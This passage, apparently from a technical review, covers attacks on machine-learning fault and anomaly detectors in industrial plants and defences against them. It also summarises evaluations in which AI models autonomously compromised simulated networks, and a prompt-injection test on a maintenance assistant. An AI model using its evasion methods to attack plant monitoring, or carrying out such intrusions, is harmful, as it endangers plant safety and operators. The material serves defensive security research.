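| Fooling a fault classifier | All 52 variables, or whichever single one worked | The model's weights, or its outputs for many inputs | Not tested |
| Hiding from an anomaly detector | Three or four well-chosen signals on average, or up to all of them | The detector and the process, or only recordings of normal operation | A few days of recordings, if the attacker didn't know the detector |
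| Poisoning a detector | One sensor | The detector and its retraining schedule | Long enough for the plant to retrain on false data |
| Making a failing machine look healthy | From one channel to every reading | The model, or similar data for training a substitute | Up to the rest of the machine's life |
| Biasing a soft sensor | Most or all of the model's inputs | The model, or a substitute | Not tested |

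The number of readings an intruder can change depends on where they get in. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) lists six places to interfere: the operator's screen, the engineering workstation (from which staff reprogram controllers), the network, the controllers, the sensors, and actuators such as valves. An intruder who tampers with a thermometer controls only its reading, while one who takes over the server that feeds the model controls every reading the model receives.

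Suppose that hiding a fault requires falsifying three particular signals out of 26. An intruder who happens to control five signals at random has all three with a probability of

(5 × 4 × 3) / (26 × 25 × 24) = 1/260

An intruder on the server is certain to have access to the best signals for an attack. The experiments in which researchers picked the best few signals for each attack therefore overstate what an intruder with a handful of sensors could do, but not what one who controls the server could do. Even on the server, the intruder needs permission to change data, and plants give far fewer people permission to change data than to read it.

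Kravchik and Shabtai divide knowledge of the model into four parts: the training data, the choice of inputs, the type of model, and the learned weights. An intruder who copies files from the historian might get something close to the training data and could guess many of the inputs. The weights and alarm thresholds may be on another machine, but several of the experiments showed that an attacker who trains a substitute model can often do without the weights.

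Knowledge of the process is harder to copy. Cary and Cebul explain in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that industrial systems are difficult to attack because they have distinct structures, proprietary communication protocols and a mixture of office and plant technology. An intruder might find a tag such as "TI-204" in the historian without knowing which vessel it belongs to or how quickly that vessel heats up.

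Intruders are also more likely to be discovered the longer an attack takes. If the plant had a 1% chance of discovering the intrusion each day, the intruder would have a 74% chance of going undetected for 30 days, but only a 16% chance for 180. This risk matters most for poisoning and for attacks that delay repairs, because both can take months to carry out. The experiments on recorded data did not include it.

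### Why not attack the controls directly?

An attacker who can rewrite sensor data may have little reason to target the monitoring model, because other ways of disrupting the process take less skill than deceiving a neural network. If the false readings reach the controllers, the controllers will respond to them and disturb the process. An intruder on the engineering workstation can change setpoints or send commands to valves without falsifying any readings.

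Sceptics are probably right that an intruder planning fast sabotage gains little by evading a detector. If a command can do its damage in ten minutes and staff take half an hour to investigate an alarm, the damage is done before they can respond.

Concealment helps an attacker more when damage builds up slowly. If an intruder makes a plant waste $1,000 of steam and feedstock an hour, a detector that exposes the problem after two hours limits the loss to $2,000. The loss reaches $720,000 if the waste stays hidden until an energy audit 30 days later.

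Kravchik and Shabtai describe how Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, sent harmful commands to the equipment while replaying valid readings to the monitoring system. It didn't have to fool a learned model, since the recorded readings were enough to mislead the staff. A detector that compares many sensors can expose a replay that covers only some of them, so a plant that installs one gives a patient intruder a reason to study the detector.

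An intruder who can't get through the barriers around the control system might still reach the model's data. The historian often exchanges data with business networks, and some vibration sensors send their readings straight to a vendor's cloud. With access to the historian or the cloud, an intruder could delay a repair, contaminate training data or hide a fault from the model.

An intruder who can tamper only with the historian or the cloud can't cause a disturbance and has to wait for one, unless a controller acts on the model's output. The operators' screens and ordinary alarms would also still show the true readings. Such tampering is therefore more likely to cause a missed repair or a slow financial loss than an explosion.

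### The same disturbances on a simulator and a real plant

Even a well-placed attacker can't assume that a detector will behave in a plant as it did in a simulation. Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, tested this by applying the same disturbances to simulated and real data.

Blakely took real and simulated recordings of normal operation and added disturbances that an attacker might cause, scaling each one to the range of the channel it altered. The real recordings came from a test facility that circulates liquid sodium and records 143 channels, and the simulated ones came from the Tennessee Eastman process, which has 53. Blakely added nine disturbances to the real data and seven to the simulated data, because the simulator lacked the equipment for the other two.

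Each disturbance had four levels of severity, and the main results are for the second. At that level, the altered values often lie far from normal operation but never leave the channel's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not go off.

The 11 detectors belonged to four families:

- Classical: T², PCA reconstruction, an isolation forest, and a change-point detector, which looks for unusual rates of change.
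- Neural: an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster.
- Dependency: two models that check whether the usual relationships between sensors still hold.
- Causal: three models that learn which variables influence which others.

The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged, with false alarms limited to 0.1%, or about three a day.

| Disturbance | Real sodium plant (classical / neural / dependency / causal) | Simulated chemical plant (same order) |
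|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors shifted together | 1.00 / 0.12 / 0.02 / 1.00 | Not possible |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 / 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.34 / 0.84 / 1.00 |
| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 / 0.12 / 0.02 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.01 / 0.01 / 1.00 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 / 0.01 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 / 0.95 / 1.00 |
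| Linked channels shifted together | 1.00 / 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.41 / 1.00 / 0.83 |
| Sensors held at implausible values | 1.00 / 0.10 / 0.02 / 0.00 | Not possible |
| Sensors made gradually noisier | 1.00 / 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.07 | 1.00 / 0.79 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Replay of earlier readings | Zero for all four families | Zero for all four families |
| Slow drift with missing readings | 1.00 / 0.10 / 0.02 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

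On the real plant, the best classical detector scored 1.00 on seven of the nine disturbances. The neural detectors never exceeded 0.12, although they had scored 0.90 and 1.00 on two disturbances on the simulator. The classical detectors also did worse on the flow oscillation, which they detected perfectly on the simulator but barely detected on the plant.

A detector with a low score may still alert an operator, because the score is the percentage of samples flagged, and an hour contains 120 samples at one every 30 seconds. A detector that flagged 12% would raise about 14 flags during an hour-long disturbance, compared with an average of 0.12 false ones in a normal hour. An operator would probably notice the difference. At 1%, there might be a single flag, which would look like any other false alarm.

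The comparison between families also somewhat favours the classical detectors, because it uses the best score from each family, chosen from four classical detectors but only two neural ones. Blakely gave each detector one configuration for both processes and did not tune the neural networks, which might have done better with tuning. For example, the autoencoder had to compress its input to four internal numbers, which may be too few for a plant with 143 channels.

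Blakely's zeros for replay show that these detectors can't recognise old data as old, but not how well replay would hide a fault. Blakely replaced normal readings with earlier normal readings from a plant that had run normally throughout. The two sets of readings looked much alike, so the detectors had little to detect. In the tests on water systems, replay had to hide a real disturbance.

Some blind spots follow from what a detector measures. The change-point detector looks at differences between successive readings, which a constant shift leaves unchanged, so it detected such shifts no better than chance. It even ranked a frozen sensor as less anomalous than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor always shows some noise. PCA reconstruction, which compares levels, separated the frozen sensors from normal data perfectly.

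Detectors that did relatively well on the simulator also tended to do relatively well on the plant. At the 0.1% budget, the two rankings disagreed on about 22% of detector pairs. This evidence is weak because the link was not statistically significant under other reasonable ways of combining the results. Engineers may be able to use a simulator to choose which detectors to try, but not to predict their detection rates on a plant.

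The study has several limits as a test of realistic attacks:

- Blakely added the disturbances to recorded data, so no controller could react to a false reading or a changed setpoint.
- The disturbances were not optimised against any detector. A stealthy attack would probably lower the classical scores.
- The detectors' training data included the period of the test, so the study doesn't show how they would cope with later changes in the plant.
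- Steady operation made up 96.4% of the plant's labelled periods, and none was a start-up or shutdown. Blakely expects neural networks to have the advantage in a plant that often changes its operating state.
- The real plant handles sodium instead of making chemicals. Differences between the two processes may explain part of the gap, as well as the difference between simulated and real data.

### Tests on real distillation data

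*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 methods, 26 based on deep learning and four classical, on data from two pilot chemical plants at the Technical University of Munich. One plant separates butanol from water by distillation, and the other purifies poly(oxymethylene) ethers.

No method was consistently the best, and the ranking changed with the plant and the performance measure. The researchers argue that the simulator does not capture the noise, complexity and irregular faults of real plants, which would help explain why average scores were so much lower than those usually reported for the simulator.

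These were faults, not attacks, and the researchers did not fix a false-alarm rate in advance. Blakely's study tested attacks and did fix the rate in advance, but it did not involve a chemical plant. Together, the two studies make it doubtful that any published detection rate from the simulator would hold in a working plant.

A detector that already misses real faults is easier to evade, and an attacker may not need to evade it at all. But an attack calculated on smooth simulated data could fail in a working plant because of real noise and unexpected changes in operation.

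Researchers can now test detectors on labelled data from real chemical processes using the *NoBOOM* collection (Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which includes data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. But adding an attack to recorded data still can't show how a controller would respond.

### Known intrusions into industrial companies

Attackers have repeatedly broken into industrial companies, including some in chemicals, oil and gas. The table lists well-known cases and what the attackers reached.

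| Year | Target | Systems reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (discovered) | Iranian uranium-enrichment plant (Stuxnet) | Controllers and the readings shown to staff | Damaged centrifuges |
| 2012 | Saudi Aramco, oil producer | Office computers | About 30,000 computers disabled; oil production continued |
| 2015 | Ukrainian electricity distributors | Operators' computers and circuit breakers | About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours |
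| 2017 | Refinery reportedly in Saudi Arabia (Triton) | Safety instrumented system | Two shutdowns |
| 2019 | Hexion and Momentive, US chemical makers | Business computers | Lost access to some systems and data |
| 2021 | Colonial Pipeline, US fuel pipeline operator | Business computers | The company stopped the pipeline for about five days |

The public accounts of these six cases don't describe an attack on a learned monitoring model. In three cases, attackers disrupted business computers, and any loss of production was indirect. In the other three, they reached systems that control or protect equipment, where simpler methods than deceiving a model were enough.

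Attacks on industrial controllers continued in 2026. According to a post on Dialectica's community site, six US agencies warned on 7 April that attackers were exploiting a weakness in a controller used across critical infrastructure. The manufacturer says a patch can't fully fix the weakness. Dispel, which sells secure remote access, cites a CISA advisory on an Iranian campaign in which attackers used valid login details to blend in with legitimate work. An intruder with a vendor's login could change a model's data without installing any malware.

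### Would anyone notice an attack on a model?

The lack of reported attacks on monitoring models is only weak evidence that none has happened. Stuxnet and Triton left malicious software that investigators could analyse, but a few altered values in a historian leave much less evidence. If a pump fails after a model predicted another month of life, the maintenance team will look for a mechanical cause or blame the model. They would suspect tampering only if someone compared the model's input with an independent record, and many plants may not keep the exact input.

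The chance of detecting an attack depends on its effect. An unexplained shutdown or release usually leads to an investigation, but a slightly high steam bill may not. A plant that finds tampering might also keep it quiet to protect its reputation, or report a general intrusion without mentioning the model.

Suppose plants notice one in five such attacks and make one in four of those public. The public then hears of 1 in 20, and the chance of hearing about none of N attacks is

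0.95ᴺ

If each attack independently had a 5% chance of being reported, the chance of no reports would still be 60% after ten attacks and would fall below 5% only after 59. The 5% rate is invented, but the example shows why an absence of reports can't rule out a small number of attacks, though it is better evidence against a large number, especially of attacks with visible consequences.

The public record could also become less complete. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had cut CISA's funding, staff and resources. CISA publishes many of the warnings about industrial systems, so a smaller agency may investigate and describe fewer incidents.

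### Does AI make access cheaper?

AI has made it much easier to break into a company network, at least under test conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

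*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. These costs cover only the use of the model, but they are tiny compared with the losses a successful attack on a plant could cause.

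The test was easier than a real intrusion in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The target was also a business network, so an intruder who wanted to alter a plant's sensor data would still have to reach the historian or the control system.

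AISI has also tested models on a simulated industrial control system. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the test in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had passed it, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models face no penalty for setting off alerts. An attacker trying to avoid detection in a real plant would have to deal with all three.

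In the challenges on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

Safeguards make the public versions of these models less useful to criminals. In OpenAI's test of attempts to get around these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can avoid such safeguards by using a less capable model whose weights anyone can download and modify.

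Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Plants may struggle to fix these quickly, because operational technology is harder to patch than ordinary software, according to Axios.

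In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, but it gives no estimate for chemical plants or their monitoring models.

Easier access also makes direct sabotage and extortion easier, so it doesn't by itself make monitoring models a more attractive target. They would become more attractive if AI also supplied the knowledge of the process that attackers lack. Cary and Cebul expect that machine-learning models of an industrial process could help advanced attackers fail less often. The poisoning experiments on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process needed such models to predict how the plant would react to false readings. The experimenters could train them on as many simulated runs as they liked, but an intruder would have only the plant's own records, which contain few of the disturbances that the attack would cause.

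## Which technical defences work, and what do they cost?

Several defences make a monitoring model harder to fool, but most have drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. A hardened model usually makes more mistakes on normal data. Checks that compare the model's readings with other evidence don't change the model, but they can add false alarms, need extra instruments or slightly disturb the process.

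### Hardening a fault classifier

Pozdnyakov and colleagues, whose six attacks fooled three fault classifiers on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, also tested six ways to protect the same networks:

- Adversarial training adds attacked samples, with their correct labels, to the training data. The network then minimises l(f(x), y) + λ · l(f(x′), y), where x′ is the attacked version of x and λ sets how much the attacked samples count.
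- Autoencoder cleaning passes the readings through a second network, trained to turn noisy readings back into clean ones, before they reach the classifier.
- Quantisation rounds every reading to the nearest of a fixed set of values, which often removes a small shift.
- Gradient regularisation penalises the network in training if a small step along its gradient changes the output.
- Distillation trains a new network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, after a setting called the temperature has evened them out.
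- The researchers' own method combines adversarial training with quantisation.

The table shows the accuracy of the temporal convolutional network (TCN). All the attack columns are for the largest shift, 0.30 standard deviations.

| Defence | Normal data | One-step attack | Iterated attack | Attack through a substitute | Lowest under any of the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
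| Adversarial training, broadest form | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder cleaning | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Quantisation, 32 values | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Gradient regularisation | about 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Distillation | about 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial training with quantisation | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

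The two approximate figures are for data with very slight random noise, which hardly affected the undefended network.

Only broad adversarial training protected against every attack, but it reduced accuracy on normal data by 13 percentage points. The loss came from the variety of attacks in the training data. A network trained on one-step attacks of a single size, 0.1 standard deviations, kept its accuracy of 0.90, but attacks of 0.05 or 0.2 standard deviations still caused it to misclassify data.

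If average accuracy were all that mattered, broad adversarial training would pay off only in a plant that was under strong attack about a fifth of the time:

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.19 ≈ 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.72 ≈ 0.76

No plant is likely to face attacks that often. But an attacker would choose a moment when a wrong label does the most harm, so the average understates the benefit. It may also understate the harm from the extra errors on normal data, because these could include missed faults, and genuine faults are much more common than attacks.

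Zhuo and colleagues report that training their classifiers on altered samples defended them against the one-variable attack and also made them more accurate. Their neural network had labelled only about three-quarters of unaltered samples correctly, so it had more room to improve.

Quantisation works only while the attacker's shift is small compared with the gap between permitted values. Suppose readings range from −4 to 4 standard deviations and the method allows 32 values, spaced 0.26 apart. A shift of 0.015 changes the rounded value of about 6% of readings, but a shift of 0.30 changes all of them. In the benchmark, quantisation kept accuracy at 0.80 or more against the smallest attacks but failed against the largest. Rounding also discards real detail. With 256 values, the network lost no accuracy on normal data but was less protected.

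Autoencoder cleaning failed more gradually. Accuracy stayed at 0.74 or above for shifts of up to 0.06 standard deviations. The method needs extra computing power, and an attacker might target the autoencoder itself, a possibility Pozdnyakov and colleagues leave for further study. Gradient regularisation helped only against small shifts and random noise. Under the largest Carlini–Wagner attack, the network performed worse with it than with no defence.

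The combined method looks attractive because it loses almost no accuracy on normal data. The table's figures appear to be for a version with 256 values, since one with 32 reached only 0.79 on normal data. The method's known weakness is the iterated attack, which reduced accuracy to 0.42.

### Why hidden gradients can look like robustness

The distilled network keeps accuracies of 0.87 and 0.81 under gradient attacks, but probably only because the attack calculation went wrong. Random noise of the same size does more damage, lowering accuracy to 0.42. The substitute attack lowers it to 0.26, which is worse than for the undefended network.

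The invented linear classifier shows how this can happen. Aligned shifts lowered its score by 1.25, from 1 to −0.25, which changed the label. If all the weights were 100 times as large, the score would start at 100 and the same shifts would lower it by 125, so the label would still change. But the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right label. That factor is 27% at a score of 1 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at a score of 100, which a computer may round to zero. If it does, the gradient-sign formula gives no direction in which to move the readings, although the border between the labels hasn't moved.

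Distillation at a high temperature can inflate a network's scores in much the same way. Pozdnyakov and colleagues call this gradient masking. An attacker can get around it by calculating the shifts on a substitute model whose gradients are intact.

The combined method shows similar signs. On the multilayer perceptron, the one-step attack left accuracy at 0.84 even at the largest size, while the iterated attack reduced it to 0.44. On the TCN, a substitute attack of size 0.03 reduced accuracy to 0.70, but one of size 0.30 reduced it only to 0.74. An attacker who can use the larger shift can also use the smaller one, so 0.74 overstates the protection.

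### Choosing alarm thresholds as a game

Engineers can also protect an anomaly detector without retraining it, by setting its alarm thresholds with an attacker in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender moves first. The defender fixes the thresholds τ, and the attacker then finds the largest false shift that raises no alarm. The defender therefore looks for thresholds that

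minimise the largest D_s(τ) among the critical sensors, subject to FA(τ) ≤ FA(τ₀) + γ

D_s is the total shift that the best stealthy attack causes in sensor s over a set period, and FA is the total number of false alarms from all detectors. τ₀ is the set of ordinary thresholds, and γ is the number of extra false alarms the plant will accept.

The researchers improve the thresholds in rounds. In each round, they lower the threshold on the sensor that an attacker can shift most, then offset the added false alarms by raising the threshold on the sensor that an attacker can shift least. They recalculate the best attack before the next round.

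Suppose a level detector and a temperature detector each have residuals that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and both have a threshold of 3. An attacker can shift the level reading by four times its threshold, or 12 units, but the temperature reading only by its threshold, or 3 units. Lowering the level threshold to 2.8 and raising the temperature threshold to 3.62 keeps the total number of false alarms the same and reduces the attacker's best shift from 12 to 11.2. The gain is small because false alarms increase steeply as a threshold falls. With five such detectors there are more false alarms to reallocate, but the most exposed detector's threshold could still fall no lower than about 2.5.

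On the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, the first step lowered the threshold for the stripper level and raised the one for reactor temperature. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this made the worst attack significantly smaller without increasing the total number of false alarms, but they show the gain only in charts. They tested the method only with linear detectors, although their neural networks were often easier to attack. They aimed for one false alarm an hour, or 24 a day. A plant that tolerated only three a day would need higher thresholds, which would let larger attacks go undetected.

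The formula counts shifts without accounting for their consequences. Raising the threshold for reactor temperature loosens a check on a safety-critical reading, so a plant using this method would want to give dangerous errors more weight.

### Protecting life predictions

In *DODEM*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) try to avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training by using adversarially retrained networks only when they suspect an attack. They keep a standard and a retrained version of each life-prediction network. To choose between them, they use a detector called the local outlier factor, which examines 37 features of each window of data, such as its average and irregularity.

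In tests on simulated jet engines, with attacks on 1% to 20% of the samples, the method reduced prediction error by up to 64.6% compared with standard training. Average reductions ranged from 21% to 49%, depending on the dataset and attack. Compared with adversarial retraining alone, the method reduced error by up to 52%, with averages from 15% to 37%. Much of the gain over retraining alone probably comes from the unattacked samples, which made up at least 80% of the data and which the retrained networks predict poorly.

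The detector is the weak point. Its average F2 score, which counts missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, was 0.89:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

A detector that caught 95% of attacks would get the same score even if 30% of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms would be higher in a plant, where attacks are much rarer than in the test. Gungor and colleagues also report the best score from several detector settings, but a plant without recorded attacks couldn't compare settings this way. Their attacks targeted the prediction networks and were not designed to evade the detector.

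Another defence is an ensemble, which averages several models in the hope that an attack on one won't fool the others. The available evidence is discouraging, since averaging didn't help Ghafouri and colleagues' detectors. Mode and Hoque's attacks on one jet-engine network also worked on others, so an average of those networks would probably have been wrong too.

Arunkumar and colleagues instead use the fact that a machine's remaining life falls by one cycle with each cycle of use, unless somebody repairs it. If the last accepted predictions were 42, 41 and 40 cycles, the next should be about 39. Their monitor subtracts the cycles used since each earlier prediction, takes the median of the results, and refers the case to a person if the new prediction differs from that median by more than a set tolerance.

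The tolerance is set by running the monitor on complete records of unattacked machines and widening the tolerance until the average share of needless referrals meets a target. A target of 5% requires at least 19 such records, more than a plant with only a few pumps of one type would have.

The table compares this monitor with a fixed range check on the simulated engines.

| Outcome | Fixed range | Monitor based on earlier predictions |
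|---|---|---|
| Hidden attack could trigger unneeded maintenance on a healthy engine | 52.9% | 4.6% |
| Hidden attack could suppress maintenance on a failing engine | 15.1% | 0% |

The monitor needlessly referred 2.7% of normal windows for review, which would mean about three reviews a day for 100 machines checked once a day. Because it compares each prediction with earlier ones it accepted, a slow drift within the tolerance could in principle move the reference, much as small monthly shifts can move a detector that the plant keeps retraining. It also needs a record of every repair, since a repair does lengthen a machine's life.

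For maintenance assistants built on language models, Arunkumar and colleagues add a fixed rule that calculates the urgency of the work from the life prediction and rejects any work order that has a different urgency. With this rule, malicious passages in retrieved documents never changed the urgency, because the rule doesn't use those documents. When the assistant relied on a defensive prompt instead, such passages changed the urgency 29% of the time. The rule doesn't stop passages that change a part number or the technician's qualification.

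### Balances and independent sensors

Mass and energy balances draw on physical laws that hold whatever a model has learned. For liquid in a tank,

inflow − outflow − rate of accumulation = 0

If a tank takes in 50 cubic metres an hour and releases 40, it should gain 10. If an attacker freezes the level reading, the mass balance is off by 10 cubic metres an hour. This check exposes a false value in any one of the three readings, but it misses an attacker who also raises the outflow reading to 50. An energy balance can similarly compare the heat a reactor should release with the heat its cooling water carries away.

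A balance also misses errors within the instruments' normal uncertainty. If two flow meters are each accurate to 0.5 cubic metres an hour, their combined uncertainty is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.7. An alarm set at three times that value would not go off for an error of 2.1 cubic metres an hour, which adds up to 17 cubic metres over an eight-hour shift.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) measured how this protection weakens as an attacker controls more of a network of people-counting sensors. When the attacker controlled one or two devices, the balance ruled out most of the useful attacks. Its benefit shrank steadily as the attacker's share of the devices grew from 1.7% to 34.5%, but never disappeared. A chemical plant has fewer flow meters and more complicated balances, so only the general pattern is likely to carry over.

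Where engineers don't have exact equations, they can fit a process model to normal records. Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, do this and compare the distribution of the last 60 residuals with the normal one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose two residuals are normally unrelated and an attack gives them a correlation of 0.8 without changing the average or spread of either. Checks on each residual alone would find nothing, but the divergence rises from 0 to

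−½ ln(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51

With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the method had a recall of 0.77 on the SWaT water-treatment testbed, compared with 0.53 for PCA, and 0.51 on the WADI water-distribution testbed, compared with 0.31 for PCA. Kreso and colleagues attribute the low recall on WADI partly to three attacks that stayed within normal noise. An attacker could also design false readings to keep the divergence the method measures small, as Ye and Tang's attack does.

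A second sensor that works on a different principle can expose a false reading that the first sensor's network accepts. For example, a pressure sensor can expose a false temperature reading from a boiling liquid, because the liquid's temperature depends on its pressure. The second sensor doesn't help if both readings pass through the same compromised server. If the budget covers only a few extra sensors, Chebolu and colleagues' visibility margin can help choose which readings to verify. Adding an independent check never lowers this margin.

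### Test signals that expose a replay

Replayed readings satisfy every balance if the attacker replaces all of them, because they were once true. Blakely's detectors flagged none of the replayed data. One solution is to add a small random signal e to a control command and check whether the readings respond to it. If a reading responds to the previous signal with strength g, its residual r contains g·eₜ₋₁, and the average

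C = (e₀r₁ + e₁r₂ + … + e_N₋₁r_N) / N

settles near g times the variance of e. In a replay, the old readings know nothing of the new signal, and C settles near zero.

A weaker test signal disturbs the process less but takes longer to detect an attack. If the response is a tenth of the reading's normal scatter, reliable detection takes about 2,500 readings, or 21 hours at one every 30 seconds. Tripling the signal's strength cuts that to a little over two hours, but causes more valve movement and more variation in the product. Test signals also miss an attack that adds a constant error to live readings, because those readings still contain the response. An attacker who can read the signal and model the response could add that response to the recording.

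Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, calculate the added signal instead of choosing it at random. They work out which readings are possible given the sensors they trust and which readings an attacker would produce, then select the signal that moves these two sets furthest apart. In a simulated drone, this exposed stealthy attacks on satellite navigation and laser ranging. The method fails if the attacker also controls the trusted sensors. The simulated attacker knew the system, the controller and the alarm threshold, but reproduced only the normal commands, without the added signal.

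### Detectors built on foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained on records from many different fields, which can forecast a new series without further training. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) adds a detector based on Google's TimesFM to a conventional one based on a process model. TimesFM forecasts each sensor separately from its recent readings, and the detector combines the differences between forecast and actual readings into one alarm statistic.

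In simulations of a mass on a spring and of a power grid, TimesFM caught attacks designed to evade the conventional detector. It also detected replays of every sensor. In the spring example, its false-alarm rate was 0.5%, compared with 2.8% for the conventional detector.

The replay result may depend on how the attack was built. The attacker looped a recording of 21 readings, and the alarms began about 20 steps after the replay did, roughly when the recording started again. A longer recording with no obvious join might go undetected for longer. The algorithm also stops updating its history after an alarm, so some of the continuing alarms may come from outdated forecasts rather than from the replay.

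Anand and colleagues also tested an attacker who could query both detectors and tried to evade them together. The attacker's effect on the estimated state fell from 0.637 to 0.007, but this result comes from ten trials with only 20 search steps each, and a longer search might find a stronger attack. Because TimesFM forecasts each sensor separately, it could also miss a slow, smooth drift that breaks the usual relationships between sensors. The study did not test a chemical process.

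### How to test a defence

A defence can look strong only because nobody has designed an attack against it. In Arunkumar and colleagues' tests, an attacker who adapted to adversarial training defeated it on 48.5% of windows. An adapted attack succeeded on 50.4% of windows against a detector that measured how far readings lay from normal data. The researchers also cite work in which adapted attacks beat each of eight published defences against prompt injection more than half the time. The accuracy of 0.72 for adversarial training on the Tennessee Eastman process is therefore the lowest under six attacks, and another attack could lower it further.

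A certificate avoids this uncertainty by proving that no attack within a stated limit can do worse. For a linear classifier the proof is short, since the largest possible change in the score is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

In the invented example, a sample with a score above 1.25 keeps its label whatever the attacker does within the limit. For a neural network, engineers have to calculate bounds for every layer in turn, and the final bound is often too loose to be useful.

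Wong and colleagues provide the clearest certified result for a soft sensor. They trained a more robust network to estimate engine fuel and proved that no sensor noise within their limits could push its mean relative error above 16.5%, whereas an attack had raised their ordinary network's error to about 44%. An error of 16.5% may still be too large for a soft sensor that helps control product quality. For predictive maintenance, Arunkumar and colleagues come closest to a certified result. Their monitor accepts only predictions within a single interval, so they can calculate the strongest attack that would go undetected exactly instead of searching for it. Both results concern engines, and there seem to be no comparable proofs for fault classifiers in chemical plants.

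Tests should also use attacks that are physically possible in a plant. Adversarial training on impossible combinations of readings may reduce accuracy to stop attacks that could never happen. Blakely points out that the process may be unable to produce a set of altered readings even if each one is within its channel's permitted range.

A false-alarm rate means little unless the reader knows how often the detector makes a decision. At a rate of 1%, a detector that decides every second raises 864 false alarms a day, compared with 29 for one that decides every 30 seconds, although many of the 864 would come in consecutive seconds. Blakely's LSTM detector produced about one score for every 20 samples, while other detectors scored each sample, so the same rate meant fewer false alarms. A useful test therefore fixes the rate in advance and reports the expected number of false alarms a day.

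When a detector misses an attack, its score alone doesn't show what to fix. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) separates three causes: an outdated model of normal operation, residuals that hardly change under attack, and poor use of the residuals when setting the alarm. Retraining might fix the first, the second may require another sensor, and the third may require a different threshold. Results for each attack also matter. Blakely found that detectors differ in which disturbances they miss, and a good average can hide an attack that a detector never catches.

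## What do plant design, standards and law require?

No defence makes a monitoring model impossible to fool, so engineers also limit what can happen when the model is wrong. Standards set the strictest limits around safety instrumented systems. They require much less of a model that only advises staff, and most of the law that applies to such a model predates it.

### Designing for a model that may be wrong

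The most important design rule is that a safety function has its own sensors, logic and valves. A monitoring model may receive a copy of the safety system's readings, but it should not be able to change the original readings, the trip limits or the bypasses. Designers can let the model request a shutdown but never block one. A fooled model could then stop the plant needlessly but couldn't keep a dangerous process running.

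Data should also leave the plant network without opening a way back in. A data diode enforces this in hardware, for example with a light source on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. An intruder who took over a model in the cloud couldn't use that link to reach the controllers. The diode doesn't protect the model, because someone could still alter the data before or after they leave. A soft sensor that feeds a controller needs to run inside the plant network, because the diode would block its estimate from coming back.

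A person who decides whether to act on the model's advice needs evidence from a source the model doesn't use. An operator learns nothing new by checking a suspicious prediction on a screen that draws on the same historian as the model, but could check it independently with a gauge on the vessel or a laboratory sample.

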